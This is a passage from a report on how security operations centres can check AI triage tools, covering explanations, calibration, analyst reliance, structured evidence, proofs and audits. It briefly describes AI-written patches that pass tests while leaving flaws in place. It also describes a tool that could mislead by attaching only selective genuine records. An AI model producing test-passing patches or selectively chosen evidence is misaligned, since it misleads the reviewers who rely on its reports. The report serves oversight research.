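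The design also has a safety rule that escalates any alert scoring between 0.45 and 0.55, because the model's predictions are uncertain in that range. With a threshold of 0.09, the rule has no effect, since the system would already escalate all of those alerts.

People do respond to confidence scores. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own experiment, reports that participants relied more on the AI and found the task less demanding when the AI's displayed confidence was high. Feature-based explanations did not improve their accuracy. Poorly calibrated scores, though, lead people to over-rely on the AI. Of the four displays in Rajhans's study, the confidence display led to the least accurate decisions, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details.

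Like a track record, a calibrated score can go out of date. If attackers change their methods, the tool may confidently score a new kind of attack as harmless, and the analyst will not be able to tell from the score that it is wrong.

### Stated blind spots

A tool could warn analysts about cases it is likely to get wrong. Rajhans suggests messages such as "Training data did not include this device type", and recommends showing evidence against the verdict alongside the evidence for it. In the running example, the tool might display a note that it has no access to travel records or backup schedules. The analyst would then know to check those before isolating the employee's machine.

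Stating what the model did not use seems more promising than explaining what it did use, because it points to information that the model lacked and the analyst may have. Such a statement also takes only a few seconds to read. But Rajhans did not test the idea, and neither did Matschak and colleagues, who also recommend telling people about known limits. And a vendor can disclose only the limits it has found.

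If every alert carried the same notice, analysts would probably stop reading it. In the phishing experiment by Cau and colleagues, participants who found the warnings more familiar were generally more likely to click past them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests showing such notices only when they apply, such as on an alert from a type of device the tool has rarely seen.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

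Another approach is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, in the hope that someone who has already thought about the case will notice when the advice is wrong.

In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, each participant made predictions about the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Half of the participants saw the AI's advice immediately, while the other half made their own prediction first and could change it after seeing the advice. Some participants in each half also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's answer.

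Making a prediction before seeing the AI's advice made over-reliance worse. People who did so had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting wrong advice. When the AI's answer differed from their first answer, they switched to it 35% of the time. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's advice.

Participants who decided first were 67% accurate before they saw the advice. Final accuracy across all participants was 73%, the same as for the AI alone. Those who decided first took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

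Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. According to Spillner and colleagues, a 2021 study found that deciding first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and another found that it improved performance. In a third, from 2022, veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they had to decide first. This study is the closest of these experiments to professional work, but agreeing less often is an improvement only if the advice people reject is mostly wrong.

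Participants in the car-price experiment also made a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, but they made more harmful switches than useful ones. Matschak and colleagues still recommend recording the user's first judgement before showing the AI's explanation, as a safeguard.

The simulated AI in Spillner's study may have made deciding first look worse than it is. The researchers chose its mistakes at random and generated the explanations with simple rules, so the explanations couldn't reveal any consistent weakness in the AI. Only four recommendations were wrong, so the result may also depend on the particular students in those cases. An experienced analyst who had just looked up where the data went would have better reason to reject wrong advice than a member of the public looking at a stranger's grades.

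Recording an analyst's judgement before they see the tool's answer is still useful for measuring the tool's influence, because it shows what they would have decided alone. A SOC could do this for a small random sample of alerts, then compare the first judgement with the analyst's final decision and with what turned out to be true. If analysts who switch to the tool's answer go from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, the tool is making their decisions worse, even if they like its explanations.

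## What analysts do with explanations at work

Analysts at work can ignore an explanation, whereas participants in an experiment usually look at whatever the researchers show them. Most analysts say in interviews that they want explanations, but in a deployment that recorded analysts' clicks, they mostly ignored them.

### What analysts say they want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals about AI-generated alerts and interviewed 24 (nine in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3). The interviewees asked mainly for signs of attack they could recognise, such as a known malicious domain, and for a recommended next step. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one said. They rarely mentioned using detailed attribution charts or uncertainty figures when time was short.

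They also wanted context. A 92% confidence that an email was phishing meant little to one SOC manager without the logs or past incidents behind it. Others wanted help connecting alerts, for example to see whether several serious ones belonged to the same attack.

Participants said they would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and evidence-backed. One analyst reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases. That ignores the time wasted on wrong information. If right information saves *s* minutes and wrong information costs *c* minutes, the average saving is

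0.6*s* − 0.4*c*,

which is positive only if *c* is less than 1.5*s*. If a good lead saves five minutes, a bad one must waste less than seven and a half. A bad lead that makes the analyst dismiss a real attack costs far more than that.

These are stated preferences, and people who volunteer for a study of explanations may like them more than most analysts do. Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. The curve summarises opinions, because they made it by assigning trust scores to interviewees' statements and averaging them. They report that explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert in a simulation, but they don't say how many analysts took part.

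Earlier interviews help explain why analysts can want explanations and still have little use for attribution charts. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues showed 18 practitioners examples of four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past cases and the history of the suspicious file or address. At least 14 thought each kind would help.

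They had two purposes in mind. Ten wanted to check whether the model was working correctly, and nine wanted to understand the security event. In the running example, a chart showing that the score depends on the unfamiliar address helps analysts check the model, while a list of the places that address has connected to helps them understand the event. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand an event. Mink and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on checking models and neglected understanding events.

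One practitioner feared that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. Another had found that alerts from every tool they came across still needed investigating, which limits how much time an explanation can save. A third thought showing evidence would make a vendor's results "more convincing" to customers, but it could also make wrong results more convincing.

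In Norway, Eriksson and Grov showed ten staff members of one SOC two alerts about network scanning (*Towards XAI in the SOC*, 2022). The first came from a hand-written rule that fires when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The second came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with one from LIME and with one from SHAP. Each explanation listed the three inputs with the highest scores.

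Participants didn't expect either alert to be quicker to analyse, and they thought the neural network's alert required more knowledge. One participant was more enthusiastic because the explanations pointed to inputs they would never have thought to check. But SHAP's second-ranked input was the packets' time to live, the same field that had let the detector nPrintML exploit a quirk in its training data. Eriksson and Grov didn't test whether the neural network's top inputs also indicate scanning on other computer networks, so what seemed a new insight may have been another quirk of the training data.

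Many participants wanted to know more about how the model worked as a whole. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details, and it seems to conflict with what analysts told Rastogi and colleagues. The setting may explain the difference, since analysts have time to be curious about a model in an interview but not while working through a queue of alerts. Some of the Norwegian analysts' requests were also about the detector's record, such as how often its past alerts had been right, which an analyst can use without understanding how the model works.

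In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 SOC practitioners, most participants valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for central decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

### The Sandia deployment

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, recorded what analysts did with explanations during real work. Their paper, *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), covers a team of eleven analysts at a large organisation. A classifier labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside office documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The analysts decided which alerts to promote to "events" for deeper investigation.

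The researchers added a TreeSHAP display showing the ten features that contributed most to each verdict. Red bars pointed towards malicious and green bars towards benign. The team already had an older explanation display, so the study compares the new display with the old one, not with having no explanation.

The researchers didn't want to interrupt the analysts, so they added code that logged clicks and mouse movements, and combined these logs with records from the incident-tracking system. They collected data for 36 days before introducing the new display and 43 days afterwards. In that time the team received 2,834 alerts connected with the classifier and promoted 17 of them.

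| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events for which an analyst opened an explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Events with a definite verdict from the classifier | 9 | 7 |
| Events in which the analyst agreed with that verdict | 9 | 6 |

The new display made no visible difference. Analysts opened an explanation for 22% of events before and 25% after. They agreed with the classifier nearly every time in both periods, and the only disagreement was over an event still under investigation.

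The numbers are too small to establish much more. Analysts opened explanations in two of eight events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Agreement could not have risen, because it was already complete. Agreement is also different from accuracy, so the data don't support the researchers' statement that explanations failed to make decisions more accurate. Events with an opened explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before and 724 minutes after, but these averages show little because each period had only two such events, and one of the later ones stayed open for almost a day.

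The researchers gave detailed figures only for the 17 promoted events. If explanations mainly helped analysts dismiss alerts, the benefit would have appeared among the other 2,817.

The display was also easy to miss. Analysts saw the classifier's verdict in their main incident system, but they had to switch to a separate file-scanning program and expand a menu to see the explanation. The researchers held a day of training, and some analysts later said they didn't use the display because they had missed it. Only one of the eleven analysts answered the survey on trust and satisfaction. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), an earlier account by the same team, nevertheless says in its summary that the explanations increased trust, a claim the 2022 paper does not repeat.

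### Why the analysts had little use for the display

Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that their initial assumption, that understanding the model's reasons would help with triage, was "a false premise". Several detectors checked the same files and often gave conflicting results. Other tools had already blocked the obvious malware, so the analysts saw mostly hard cases. Knowing the reasons for one detector's result does not settle a disagreement among several, and the analysts had quicker ways to settle it, such as examining the file itself.

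The classifier had judged 11 of the 17 events benign. For those, the display would mostly have listed features that made the file look harmless, and the analyst would still have had to find out what was suspicious about it. Many features also had obscure names, such as "pdf text keyword view", and the display didn't show where in the PDF they occurred. To check the explanation, an analyst had to open the file, the step the explanation might have saved.

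This diagnosis is plausible, and it fits the experiment by Roch and colleagues, whose participants seem to have judged domains by their own criteria. But the deployment doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that analysts would have used the display if it had been on their main screen. Poor placement is a common problem. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the most persistent barriers to explanations in SOCs are weak integration with other tools, formats that don't match the concepts analysts work with, and delays during live investigations. The Sandia display had at least the first two of these problems.

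Analysts use an AI system's output when it does part of their own work. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts could use the investigation agent on real tickets during the last four months of fieldwork. When they used it, they reused its output in their closing reports more than 90% of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to how easy the output was to verify. The agent laid out its evidence as an analyst would, and after feedback from the analysts, the researchers had it take a screenshot of each page it looked up. They estimate that the most frequent users saved 30–50% of the time per ticket, although this relies on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes.

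A reuse rate of 90% doesn't show that the output was right, because over-reliance would produce the same figure. The analysts were also experienced volunteers, and the agent's designers worked beside them. The two deployments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Still, one difference is that the agent saved its users a series of lookups, while the Sandia display gave analysts more to read.

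### What the model's maintainers needed

The explanations interested a different group, the people who train the classifier and monitor its performance. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three of them for an hour each. People in this group look for wrong verdicts and borderline cases, establish whether each file is really malicious, and decide whether adding it to the training data would improve the model. What the model is responding to matters for the first and third of these steps.

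They found the display incomplete. All three wanted a measure of the model's confidence because they thought a verdict would be hard to evaluate without one. They also thought that showing only ten features out of hundreds could be confusing. Suppose the ten largest contributions add up to 0.60 towards malicious, and hundreds of small ones add up to 0.55 towards benign. The verdict is then very close to uncertain, but the chart shows strong evidence of malware. Showing the two totals beside the chart would solve this problem.

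Other requests included a definition of each feature, its average importance across all files, and the content in the file that triggered it. The maintainers also wanted to find similar files and to examine many cases at once, because a developer deciding whether to add a feature needs to see a pattern of mistakes.

These are also stated preferences, and from only three people. Nyre-Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether maintainers later used the display or built better models with it. The best evidence that explanations help developers is still the faults that developers have used them to find in models, such as the classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" in message headers.

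The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If the model wrongly labels a file benign, an analyst accepts the verdict, and the maintainer adds the file to the training data as a confirmed benign example, the next version will be more confident in the same mistake. Any tool that learns from its users' decisions, including Microsoft's Guided Response, has this risk. Maintainers could reduce it by training on cases that an analyst judged without seeing the model's verdict.

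### Can analysts explain their own decisions?

Discussions of explainable AI often assume that analysts reason openly and that they need the machine to do the same. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested the first assumption in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They reviewed 257 documents and found only one comparable earlier study, which had four participants.

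Their own study involved twelve full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. In April 2025, each analyst worked alone on six real cases from the SOC, using its usual tools but no AI. Four cases were false alarms and two were real threats. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide which were which and write a reason for each decision.

They decided correctly in 60 of 72 cases (83%). Calling every case a false alarm would have been right 67% of the time, so the alarms were assessable by this report's definition. But of the 57 correct decisions that came with a reason, only 22 (39%) had one that reflected the actual cause. The acceptable reasons in the case-by-case results below add up to 23 rather than 22, a small discrepancy in the paper.

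| Case | Actual cause | Correct decisions (of 12) | Acceptable reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheduled scan by the company's own security scanner | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | Blocked attempt to contact a malware control server | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | Windows checking its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Repeated transmissions on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
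| 6 | Malicious script that security software had quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The gap is clearest in Case 2. Eleven analysts correctly recognised a false alarm, but only one identified the developers' testing. Some said the traffic simply felt normal, and Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided many of the correct decisions.

Experience and confidence were poor guides to who could explain a decision. Someone with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, while a participant who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good reasons. Three of the best performers compared several log fields and looked up machines in the company's asset database. Many participants complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the database. They apparently couldn't find it quickly enough, so better search and layout might have helped them more than extra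 data.

The researchers put wrong and vague reasons in the same category, so the other 61% of reasons were not all false. For example, they rejected the answer that security software had recognised a file as malicious, which was true but would apply to any alert from that software. They acknowledge that some analysts may have known the cause but described it badly. Most analysts said they had too little time, and the exercise didn't let them consult a colleague, as 92% of them would at work when unsure.

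Deciding what counted as a good reason was difficult. Three reviewers graded the answers and initially agreed on 82% of the grades. The one accepted reason in Case 2 was "developer test", which one reviewer had rejected as too vague. The correct decision in Case 4 is also uncertain. The paper treats the alert as a false alarm in its main text, but as a true alarm in a footnote, because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls to 75%.

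### What this means for machines' reasons

If a SOC accepted only decisions that came with the correct cause, it would have to reject most of these analysts' correct decisions. It would be odd to hold a triage tool to that standard but exempt the analysts who work with it. Both can make correct decisions even when they can't produce a good explanation, so a SOC should measure accuracy and explanation quality separately.

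There are still good reasons to expect fuller explanations from a tool than from an analyst. An analyst is accountable for the decision and may remember the case when a colleague asks about it. A tool can repeat the same mistake across thousands of alerts before anyone notices. Software can also record every search it runs with almost no overhead, whereas writing down every step would slow an analyst considerably.

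Reasons also help with tuning. An analyst who correctly dismisses Case 2 because it feels normal has handled only that alert. If the analyst can also identify the developers' rule, they can ask an engineer to stop the alarm from recurring.

The results also weaken the case for a popular way of validating explanations, checking whether they match what experts say. If a tool identified the true cause of every alarm in this study, its explanations would clearly match the analysts' own written reasons only about 40% of the time, and analysts who compared the two might conclude that the tool was unreliable. The 40% does not apply directly to the test by Kalakoti and colleagues, who asked analysts which inputs generally indicate an important alert. But it does show the risk of treating analysts' stated reasons as the correct answers.

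Researchers could instead use cases whose causes they have established independently. Moosmann and colleagues did this by checking each alarm against the SOC's incident documentation and asset database. An explanation that matched the established cause would be correct about the event, but it might not be faithful to the model.

When SOCs train a language model on analysts' closing notes, the notes may contain mostly correct verdicts with vague or mistaken reasons, and the model could reproduce both. Keeping only the notes with correct verdicts would not remove the bad reasons.

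### Which role needs which explanation

People in a SOC make different decisions, so they need different explanations. The table applies the findings to the running example, in which a tool recommends isolating an employee's machine after an unusual login and a large transfer.

| Role | What they have to decide | Most useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Triage analyst | Whether to dismiss or escalate, within minutes | One or two facts to check, such as the new address and the destination of the data |
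| Investigator | What happened and how far it spread | A timeline of the logins, the transfer and related activity on other machines, with links to the logs |
| Model maintainer | Whether and how to change the model | Every feature's contribution and definition, the model's confidence, and similar cases with known outcomes |
| Manager | Which recommendations need human review, and how much risk to accept | A calibrated score, the tool's error rates and a plain summary of the incident |
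| Auditor | Whether the decision was justified at the time | The evidence available then, the tool's version and settings, and a record of who decided what |

An attribution helps a triage analyst mainly when it leads to a fact the analyst can check quickly. Recommended next steps also save time, but they can conflict with the SOC's playbook of approved instructions for each kind of incident. One manager told Mink and colleagues that the playbook already covered what to do. Another warned that specific advice is riskier than a general explanation because a wrong suggestion could make an incident worse.

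Investigators have more time and need to connect events. Similar past cases can help if they are recent and come from the same organisation. One developer told Mink and colleagues that examples from a much larger population had confused people.

Managers like confidence scores because they are easy to turn into rules. One manager suggested investigating by hand whenever the tool's confidence was below 70%. Such a rule works only if the scores are calibrated, and 70% may be far too low for automatic dismissals because a missed intruder can do so much damage.

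Auditors need a record that stays the same after the model changes. Rastogi and colleagues recommend storing each explanation with the time, the model's version and settings, and details of its training data. An explanation generated from the current model months later would not show what the analyst saw.

Faithful explanations matter most to maintainers, who may otherwise fix the wrong part of the model, and to auditors who have to establish how the tool reached its output.

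The roles describe tasks more than job titles. The tier 3 analysts in the study by Rastogi and colleagues wanted details about the model partly because they refine detection rules, which overlaps with a maintainer's work. The team in the Sandia study had no tiers, and one of the three maintainers also worked as an analyst. A tool that chose explanations by job title alone would often show people the wrong one. It would be safer to show the short version first and let anyone with permission open the rest.

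These recommendations come mostly from interviews, and none of the deployments included a test of whether matching explanations to roles improves decisions. A SOC could find out by logging which explanations people open, as the Sandia researchers did, and by recording whether each decision later proved right, including decisions to dismiss.

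## Checking the recommendation against independent evidence

An analyst can phone the employee in the running example, or look up where the data went, without knowing anything about the model that recommended isolating the machine. A SOC can therefore use a tool that supplies evidence analysts can check independently, instead of an account of its reasoning. This works best when checking the evidence is much easier than finding it. An agent may need twenty searches to find the backup record that settles a case, but the analyst only has to open that record.

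### From proofs to bare statements

Forms of evidence differ in how much the analyst still has to take on trust. The table starts with the strongest.

| Evidence | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run a proof checker | Whether it proves the property that matters |
| Flaw reproduced in a test system | Run the supplied input and watch the result | Whether attackers could use the flaw on the real system |
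| Log entries | Repeat the search | Whether other entries contradict them |
| Cited threat report | Read it and compare the details | Whether the report is right and fits this incident |
| Bare statement | Investigate from scratch | Everything |

A machine-checked proof is a chain of logical steps that a small program, the proof checker, can verify one by one. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models. If the model hallucinates, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again, so the user needs to trust only the checker.

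Log entries need to be independent of the attacker as well as the AI tool. An intruder who controls an employee's machine may be able to edit its logs, so the firewall's record of a data transfer is safer evidence than the machine's own.

If the recommendation cites a threat report, the analyst can catch an invented citation by confirming that the report exists and mentions the address in question. But the address may have been reassigned since the report was written, and two reports that copied the same source count as one piece of evidence.

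Log entries are usually the best evidence a tool can provide about an incident, because no proof can establish facts such as whether an employee is in a hotel.

### Checking the advice to isolate the machine

The times below are rough estimates for a company that can search its logs from one place.

| Check | Time | Suggests an intruder | Suggests the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the unfamiliar address | 1 minute | A known source of attacks | A hotel's internet connection |
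| Find the transfer's destination in the firewall records | 2 minutes | A service the machine has never used | The service that received earlier backups |
| Search every machine for logins from the address | 2 minutes | Attempts on other people's accounts | No other attempts |
| Look for a matching job in the backup service's records | 5 minutes | No job at that time | A job of the same size at that time |
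| Phone the employee | 2 to 15 minutes | The employee didn't log in | The employee logged in and started a backup |
| Copy and examine the machine's disk | Several hours | Attack tools | Only ordinary software |

The analyst should take the phone number from the company directory, because an intruder with the employee's password may also be answering their messages.

The best checks are those whose results differ most between the two explanations. Suppose an intruder and a travelling employee are equally likely, and a matching backup job exists in 95% of the harmless cases but only 1% of intrusions. Finding the job lowers the probability of an intruder from 50% to about 1%, and finding no job raises it to about 95%.

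Looking up the address is quicker but can be much less useful. Suppose lists of malicious addresses include the address in 40% of intrusions and 1% of harmless cases. A match raises the probability of an intrusion from 50% to about 98%, but the absence of a match lowers it only to about 38%. If a missed intruder does ten times as much harm as a needless isolation, isolation is the better choice above about 9%, so it is still the better choice without a match.

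A tool could run the first four checks and attach the results. The analyst would then spend the time reading records instead of searching for them.

### Experiments with structured evidence

Three small studies suggest that people investigate alerts better when somebody has organised the evidence for them. None gave participants an AI's verdict to accept or reject, so the studies are only indirect evidence of how people assess AI recommendations.

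Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, worked with senior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven to write a list of 13 checks in four stages. The analyst first considers whether the alert is relevant, including how easily its rule misfires. They then look at past and surrounding alerts, followed by the logs and the affected machine. Finally, they consider the evidence that an attack took place and succeeded, though the list doesn't prescribe a verdict.

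Ten junior analysts, five with the list and five without it, each judged 80 alerts. The researchers graded their decisions on the subset of alerts that a senior analyst had labelled in a blind review.

| Correct decisions | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts worth escalating | 39 of 44 | 29 of 44 |
| Other alerts | 53 of 56 | 53 of 56 |
| Total | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Analysts who used the list made the correct decision 92% of the time, compared with 82% for those without it. The researchers describe the analysts with the list as 2.5 times more likely to be accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (92 to 8 against 82 to 18). The whole improvement was on the alerts where mistakes do the most harm. If a missed attack does 10 units of harm and a needless escalation does 1, the list reduced the harm from 153 units to 53.

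Analysts without the list typically dismissed alerts after a single check. One dismissed traffic to a malware control server because it contained fewer than 50 packets, a cut-off relevant to password-guessing attacks. The list wouldn't prevent that mistake, but it would prompt the analyst to look at other evidence too.

The first five analysts recruited got the list and extra training in using it, and the next five got neither, so the comparison was not randomised. Two of the analysts without the list made 9 of that group's 15 mistakes on alerts worth escalating, so much of the difference could come from who happened to be in which group. The researchers also didn't measure whether the list slowed analysts down.

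In a follow-up, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) built the four stages into the SOC's search software. The software filled in some facts automatically and offered ready-made searches, such as one showing how often the same alert had appeared before. Four analysts used it for 36 investigations, and the researchers compared them with five earlier analysts who had worked without it.

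On attack alerts, analysts with the software looked at related alerts every time, while those without it did so half the time. The median number of actions fell from 8 to 5.5. On harmless alerts, the number of actions did not fall, and one analyst kept investigating after establishing that no connection had succeeded. The study measured how analysts gathered information, not whether they reached the right verdict. It also used the same SOC and apparently the same alerts as the first study, so the two aren't fully independent.

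In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested software that selects which facts about an alert to show. It learned from simulated analysts which facts to select, and presents evidence for and against each possible classification without recommending one. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified four alerts using all the facts and four similar ones using the selected facts.

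Participants' accuracy rose from 65.4% (34 of 52 decisions correct) to 86.5% (45 of 52), and their average time per alert fell by 24%, from 187 to 142 seconds. Seven of the 11 extra correct decisions were on false alarms that were difficult for the software's own classifier.

Both versions included SHAP charts, so adding explanations can't account for the gain. It more likely came from giving participants fewer facts to read. A third version let them switch between the selected facts and the full set, and accuracy was again 65.4%. But that version always came last, so tiredness may have affected the result. Each of the three studies had so few participants that the size of any benefit for working analysts remains very uncertain.

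### Proofs about software

Software flaws are a good way to test the practice of asking AI models for evidence instead of reasons. Models report thousands of flaws, and people can often check a report by running the program.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to make them crash. This testing covers only the inputs tried, whereas a proof can cover every input up to a stated size. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

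EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs establish that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for its specified inputs of less than 64 megabytes. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Proofs of either length are far too long to read, but they don't need to be read once a checker has accepted them.

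People have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under what assumptions. A library proven not to crash could still send one customer's files to another.

The proofs for the 123 libraries also assume a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, which is much less common than the x86 processors in most servers. That restriction may not last, since *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program running on x86. The proof covers the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

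### Reproducing a flaw and fixing it

Most flaw reports don't include a proof. The next best evidence is an input that triggers the flaw, because the program's maintainers can try it on a test copy. If the input crashes the program, the result is hard to dispute, but many flaws don't cause crashes.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs in which software breaks unstated rules for how it should behave. For example, a web shop might let one customer open another's invoice. The page loads normally, so an automated test has nothing to detect. Somebody who knows the shop's rules has to recognise the error.

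Reproduction is also better at confirming a flaw than at confirming a repair. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two mid-2026 AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write patches for six serious flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Some added code that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. A patch that blocks the original attack may still let a slightly different one succeed.

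### Project Glasswing and the shortage of reviewers

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source programs and keeps a public ledger of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

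| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – Duplicates | 1,654 |
| – Withdrawn | 419 |
| – Marked fixed | 217 |
| – Not yet reported | 193 |

Limited capacity for human review is one cause of the gap between findings and fixes. By 8 October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and it said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". If the reviews began when the project did, Anthropic reviewed about 230 candidates a week. The models added about 1,500 findings a week between early September and early November.

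Anthropic has responded by passing some of the checking to maintainers. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who had asked for everything, and it launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. This helps projects with experts to spare, but at other projects it only shifts the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers.

The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 34 of these had been published. Curl had decided that 19 of the 34 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet assessed the other nine. Six of the 25 assessed reports (24%) were therefore real vulnerabilities, compared with a true-positive rate of 94.2% in Anthropic's ledger. Curl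 may not be representative, and its reports may not have gone through the same review as those used to calculate Anthropic's rate.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, also questions how the 94.2% accounts for duplicates and withdrawn findings. Counting a duplicate as correct is defensible, since the flaw may be real, but the maintainer gains nothing from a second report and still has to spend time recognising it as a duplicate.

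The 217 fixes don't measure accuracy either. A fix is good evidence that a report was right, but a real flaw can stay unfixed because nobody has had time to repair it. The ledger also seems to undercount, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that the criticism is only partly right. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products, for example, never appear in the ledger.

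A SOC could face the same shortage of reviewers if its agent produces hundreds of well-documented investigations a day. Good evidence shortens each review, but total review time still grows with the number of recommendations.

### When the evidence runs out

Dismissals are harder to check than accusations. One record of stolen data can establish an attack, whereas a dismissal often rests on searches that found nothing, as it did for many of the attacks that the agents in ALERT-BENCH missed. How much an empty search means depends on how likely it was to find something. Let *p* be the probability of an intruder before the search, and *s* the chance that the search would find traces of one. After an empty search, the probability is

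*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Suppose *p* is 9%, as for a typical alert in the earlier base-rate example. A search that would find 95% of intruders lowers the probability to 0.5% if it finds nothing. A search that would find only 20% of them, perhaps because it covered one machine for one hour, lowers it to 7.3%. Both searches would appear in a report as "no suspicious activity found".

A tool can also mislead using only genuine records. In the running example, it could support a dismissal by attaching four earlier backups and leaving out the unfamiliar address. The analyst could verify every attached record and still reach the wrong conclusion. A fixed list of checks, like the one from Kersten and colleagues, reduces this risk because the tool has to report the same items whatever its verdict, and a missing item is easy to see. The analyst can also run one search that the tool didn't choose.

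Attackers influence the evidence too. An intruder who has read the employee's calendar could send the stolen files on a Friday evening, when a large transfer looks normal.

Sometimes there isn't time to check first. Suppose it takes ten minutes to reach the employee. If there is an intruder, the files stolen in those ten minutes do 2 units of harm, and disconnecting an innocent employee for ten minutes does 0.1. Disconnecting first is better whenever the probability of an intruder is above

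0.1 / (0.1 + 2),

or about 5%. The analyst can then make the phone call with the machine offline and reconnect it if the employee confirms the backup.

### Trial runs and blind audits

Before relying on a tool, a SOC can run it alongside its analysts for a few months. The tool records its recommendations while the analysts work the same alerts without seeing its output. A senior analyst then reviews the cases where the analysts' decisions differ from the tool's recommendations.

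The staff's decisions are an imperfect check on the tool. In the experiment by Kersten and colleagues, junior analysts working in their usual way missed 15 of the 44 alerts worth escalating, so a tool that disagrees with them may well be right. The senior analyst should judge each disagreement without knowing which verdict came from the tool. The senior analyst should also review a sample of the agreements, because the tool and the staff may make the same mistakes.

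Once the tool is in use, the SOC can audit its dismissals by having an experienced analyst judge a random sample of them without seeing the tool's verdicts. The SOC can mix in some escalated alerts, because an analyst who knew that the tool had dismissed every alert might expect them all to be harmless. Replaying recorded attacks, as Kersten and colleagues did to create their attack alerts, would also show how many attacks the analyst misses.

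Suppose the tool dismissed 9,000 alerts last month and the reviewer finds three attacks among 300 of them. The best estimate is that the tool missed 90 attacks, but with so few found, the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 260. At ten minutes an alert, the review takes 50 hours. Kersten and colleagues had their senior analyst label only 50 of the 200 alerts because this work takes so much time. Reviewing a smaller sample every week and adding up the results is easier to fit in, but the count has to start again after a major update to the tool.

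### Matching scrutiny to the harm of a mistake

A SOC can reserve its reviewers' time for the recommendations that would do the most damage if wrong. The table lists suggested levels of evidence to require for different actions.

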